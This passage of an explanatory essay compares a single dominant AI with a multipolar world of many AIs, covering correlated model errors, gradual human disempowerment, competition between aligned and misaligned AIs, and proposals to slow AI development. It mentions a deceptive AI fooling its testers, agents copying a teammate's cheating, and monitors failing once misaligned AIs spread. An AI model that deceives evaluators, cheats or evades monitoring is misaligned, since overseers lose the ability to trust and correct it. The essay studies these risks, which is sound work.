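A singleton would provide these benefits only if it wanted to, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Millions of people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, but they would have had nowhere to go under a world government of the same kind.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people, who would compete to run it. The organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool it. Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous, because other nuclear powers might attack first if they believed that one country was about to take control of the world.

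Naam, who doubts that AI self-improvement can sustain itself, also prefers a multipolar outcome. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on one well-designed AI, with a "Plural" world, where it comes from billions of people with access to powerful AIs. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world, as with earlier technologies. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. A reader objected that diversity isn't automatically good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

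The Foresight essay suggests ways to make a multipolar world safer. Developers could build many specialised AI services instead of one general agent. Personal AIs could find and negotiate agreements between people, which might solve some coordination problems without a central authority. Engineers could also copy the design of seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each program access only to what it needs, so breaking into one part does not expose the rest. A singleton could build its software this way too, but that would not protect people from the singleton.

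### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose Lag-Attack-Defense model estimates how likely a single power is, tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of the AIs will be aligned. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

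How much having many AIs helps people depends on how many aligned ones they need. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least five are aligned is 98%, but the chance that at least 20 are is only 0.2%. A larger population makes the aligned share more likely to be close to 10%, which is good for people if that is enough and bad if they need more.

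Wars between AIs could also kill people who had no part in them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if long conflicts are likely, people might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single AI. For example, if a divided world had a 1% chance each year of a war that wiped out humanity, its chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 230 years.

### Would the AIs fail independently?

The figures of 98% and 0.2% assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, so a flaw in one AI might appear in all of them. Suppose there is some chance that a shared cause decides the outcome for all 100 AIs, in which case there is a 10% probability that all of them are aligned and a 90% probability that none are.

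| Chance of a shared cause | At least 5 of 100 aligned | At least 20 of 100 aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 54% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a hundred AIs are no safer than one.

Current models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

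Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The models may have agreed partly because some applicants really were unqualified.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Any forecasters' errors would correlate to some extent, because an unlikely event surprises nearly everyone.

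These studies measure knowledge and judgement, but models that make the same factual mistakes could still have different goals. In Vaid's experiments, for instance, many AI agents copied a teammate's cheating, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Alignment failures are therefore probably partly correlated across models. Making AIs more varied would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it could also make them harder to align with a single method.

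### Gradual disempowerment

Even if most AIs start out aligned, competition could later push human interests aside. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI seizing power or disobeying its instructions.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

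If AIs could do all this work better, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. A country that relied on human soldiers and officials would likewise fall behind its rivals. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their work.

This weakens Naam's appeal to history, because the plural societies of the last century all needed human workers, while AI societies could be just as plural without needing any.

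People might not become poor at first. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They could buy twice as much if prices stayed the same, but their share of all income would fall from 100% to 2%. AIs could then outbid them for land and energy, and people might no longer be able to afford food and housing.

More competition among AIs would not necessarily help people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models bargaining between people and AIs. In the model, an AI that does not care about people shares resources with them only in return for something it needs, or to avoid harm they could do to it. If people cannot harm it and their cooperation adds 2% to its output, it will give them at most 2% of the resources. Competition among AIs for human partners could raise the human share to that limit but not past it. If people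 needed 5% to be as well off as they were before AI, they would be worse off however many AIs there were.

AIs that do care about people might also lose out to AIs that don't. Suppose aligned AIs leave 5% of their resources to people, misaligned AIs leave nothing, and each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps. The ratio of aligned to misaligned AIs then falls by 5% in every round of growth. If 90% of AIs were aligned at the start, misaligned ones would be the majority after 43 rounds.

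Punishing misaligned AIs could prevent this. If *x* is the share that aligned AIs leave to people, *q* is the chance of catching a misaligned AI, and *s* is the share of its resources that it then loses, misaligned AIs spread when

*s* × *q* < *x*

A misaligned AI with a 20% chance of losing half its resources loses 10% on average, which outweighs its 5% advantage. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. With these numbers, punishment stops working once half the AIs are misaligned. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, 90% are misaligned from the start, so the aligned AIs' 10% share would shrink.

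Mohseni counts any loss as a punishment, including when developers retire an AI or customers leave it, so people can still influence which AIs spread. The model also assumes that AIs spread faster when they keep more resources. But an AI with modest goals might leave people alone, since it would gain little by taking what they have.

A singleton would not need human workers either. If it cared about people, it could keep supporting them without losing ground to a rival, but if it did not, no other AI could protect them.

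### What would delay change for people?

Even if light-speed delay kept AIs diverse, it would not secure a place for people. Two AIs on opposite sides of the planet could exchange 25 rounds of messages in the five seconds a person might take to say a sentence.

Fast AIs would therefore wait much less time to hear from each other than from a person in the same room. For an AI running a million times faster than a human, the person's sentence would last 58 subjective days, while a message to the far side of the Earth would take 28 subjective hours. A four-year presidential term would last four million subjective years. People could not follow arguments between such AIs in real time and would need other AIs to represent them.

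Human institutions already struggle to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the problem to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in.

Light-speed delay could better protect people who settled around another star before a singleton on Earth controlled every launch. But it would also protect a settlement of misaligned AIs, since anyone trying to punish them would learn what they had done only years later.

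### How would slowing development affect the number of powers?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

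Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would let a government block models it judged unsafe, and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

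A waiting period would make it harder for one company to turn a small lead into control. If it slowed AI progress so that capability doubled every two months instead of every month, a company with a three-month lead would have 2.8 times its rivals' capability instead of 8 times. Several powers would then be more likely to survive.

The effect between countries depends on whether others also wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits could use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese companies kept going, although American companies could make some progress in the meantime. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would combine the law with export controls on AI chips, which would slow China as well.

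Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models says that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. Amodei's proposal, by contrast, would apply only to the leading companies, so a smaller company could keep catching up until it was advanced enough for the law to cover it.

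Other proposals go further. NPR reports that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a halt to training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wants to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban that worked everywhere would prevent both a superintelligent singleton and a world of rival superintelligences. But if countries enforced it through a body that none of them could overrule, that body might come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though people would be in charge and many weaker AIs would still be running.
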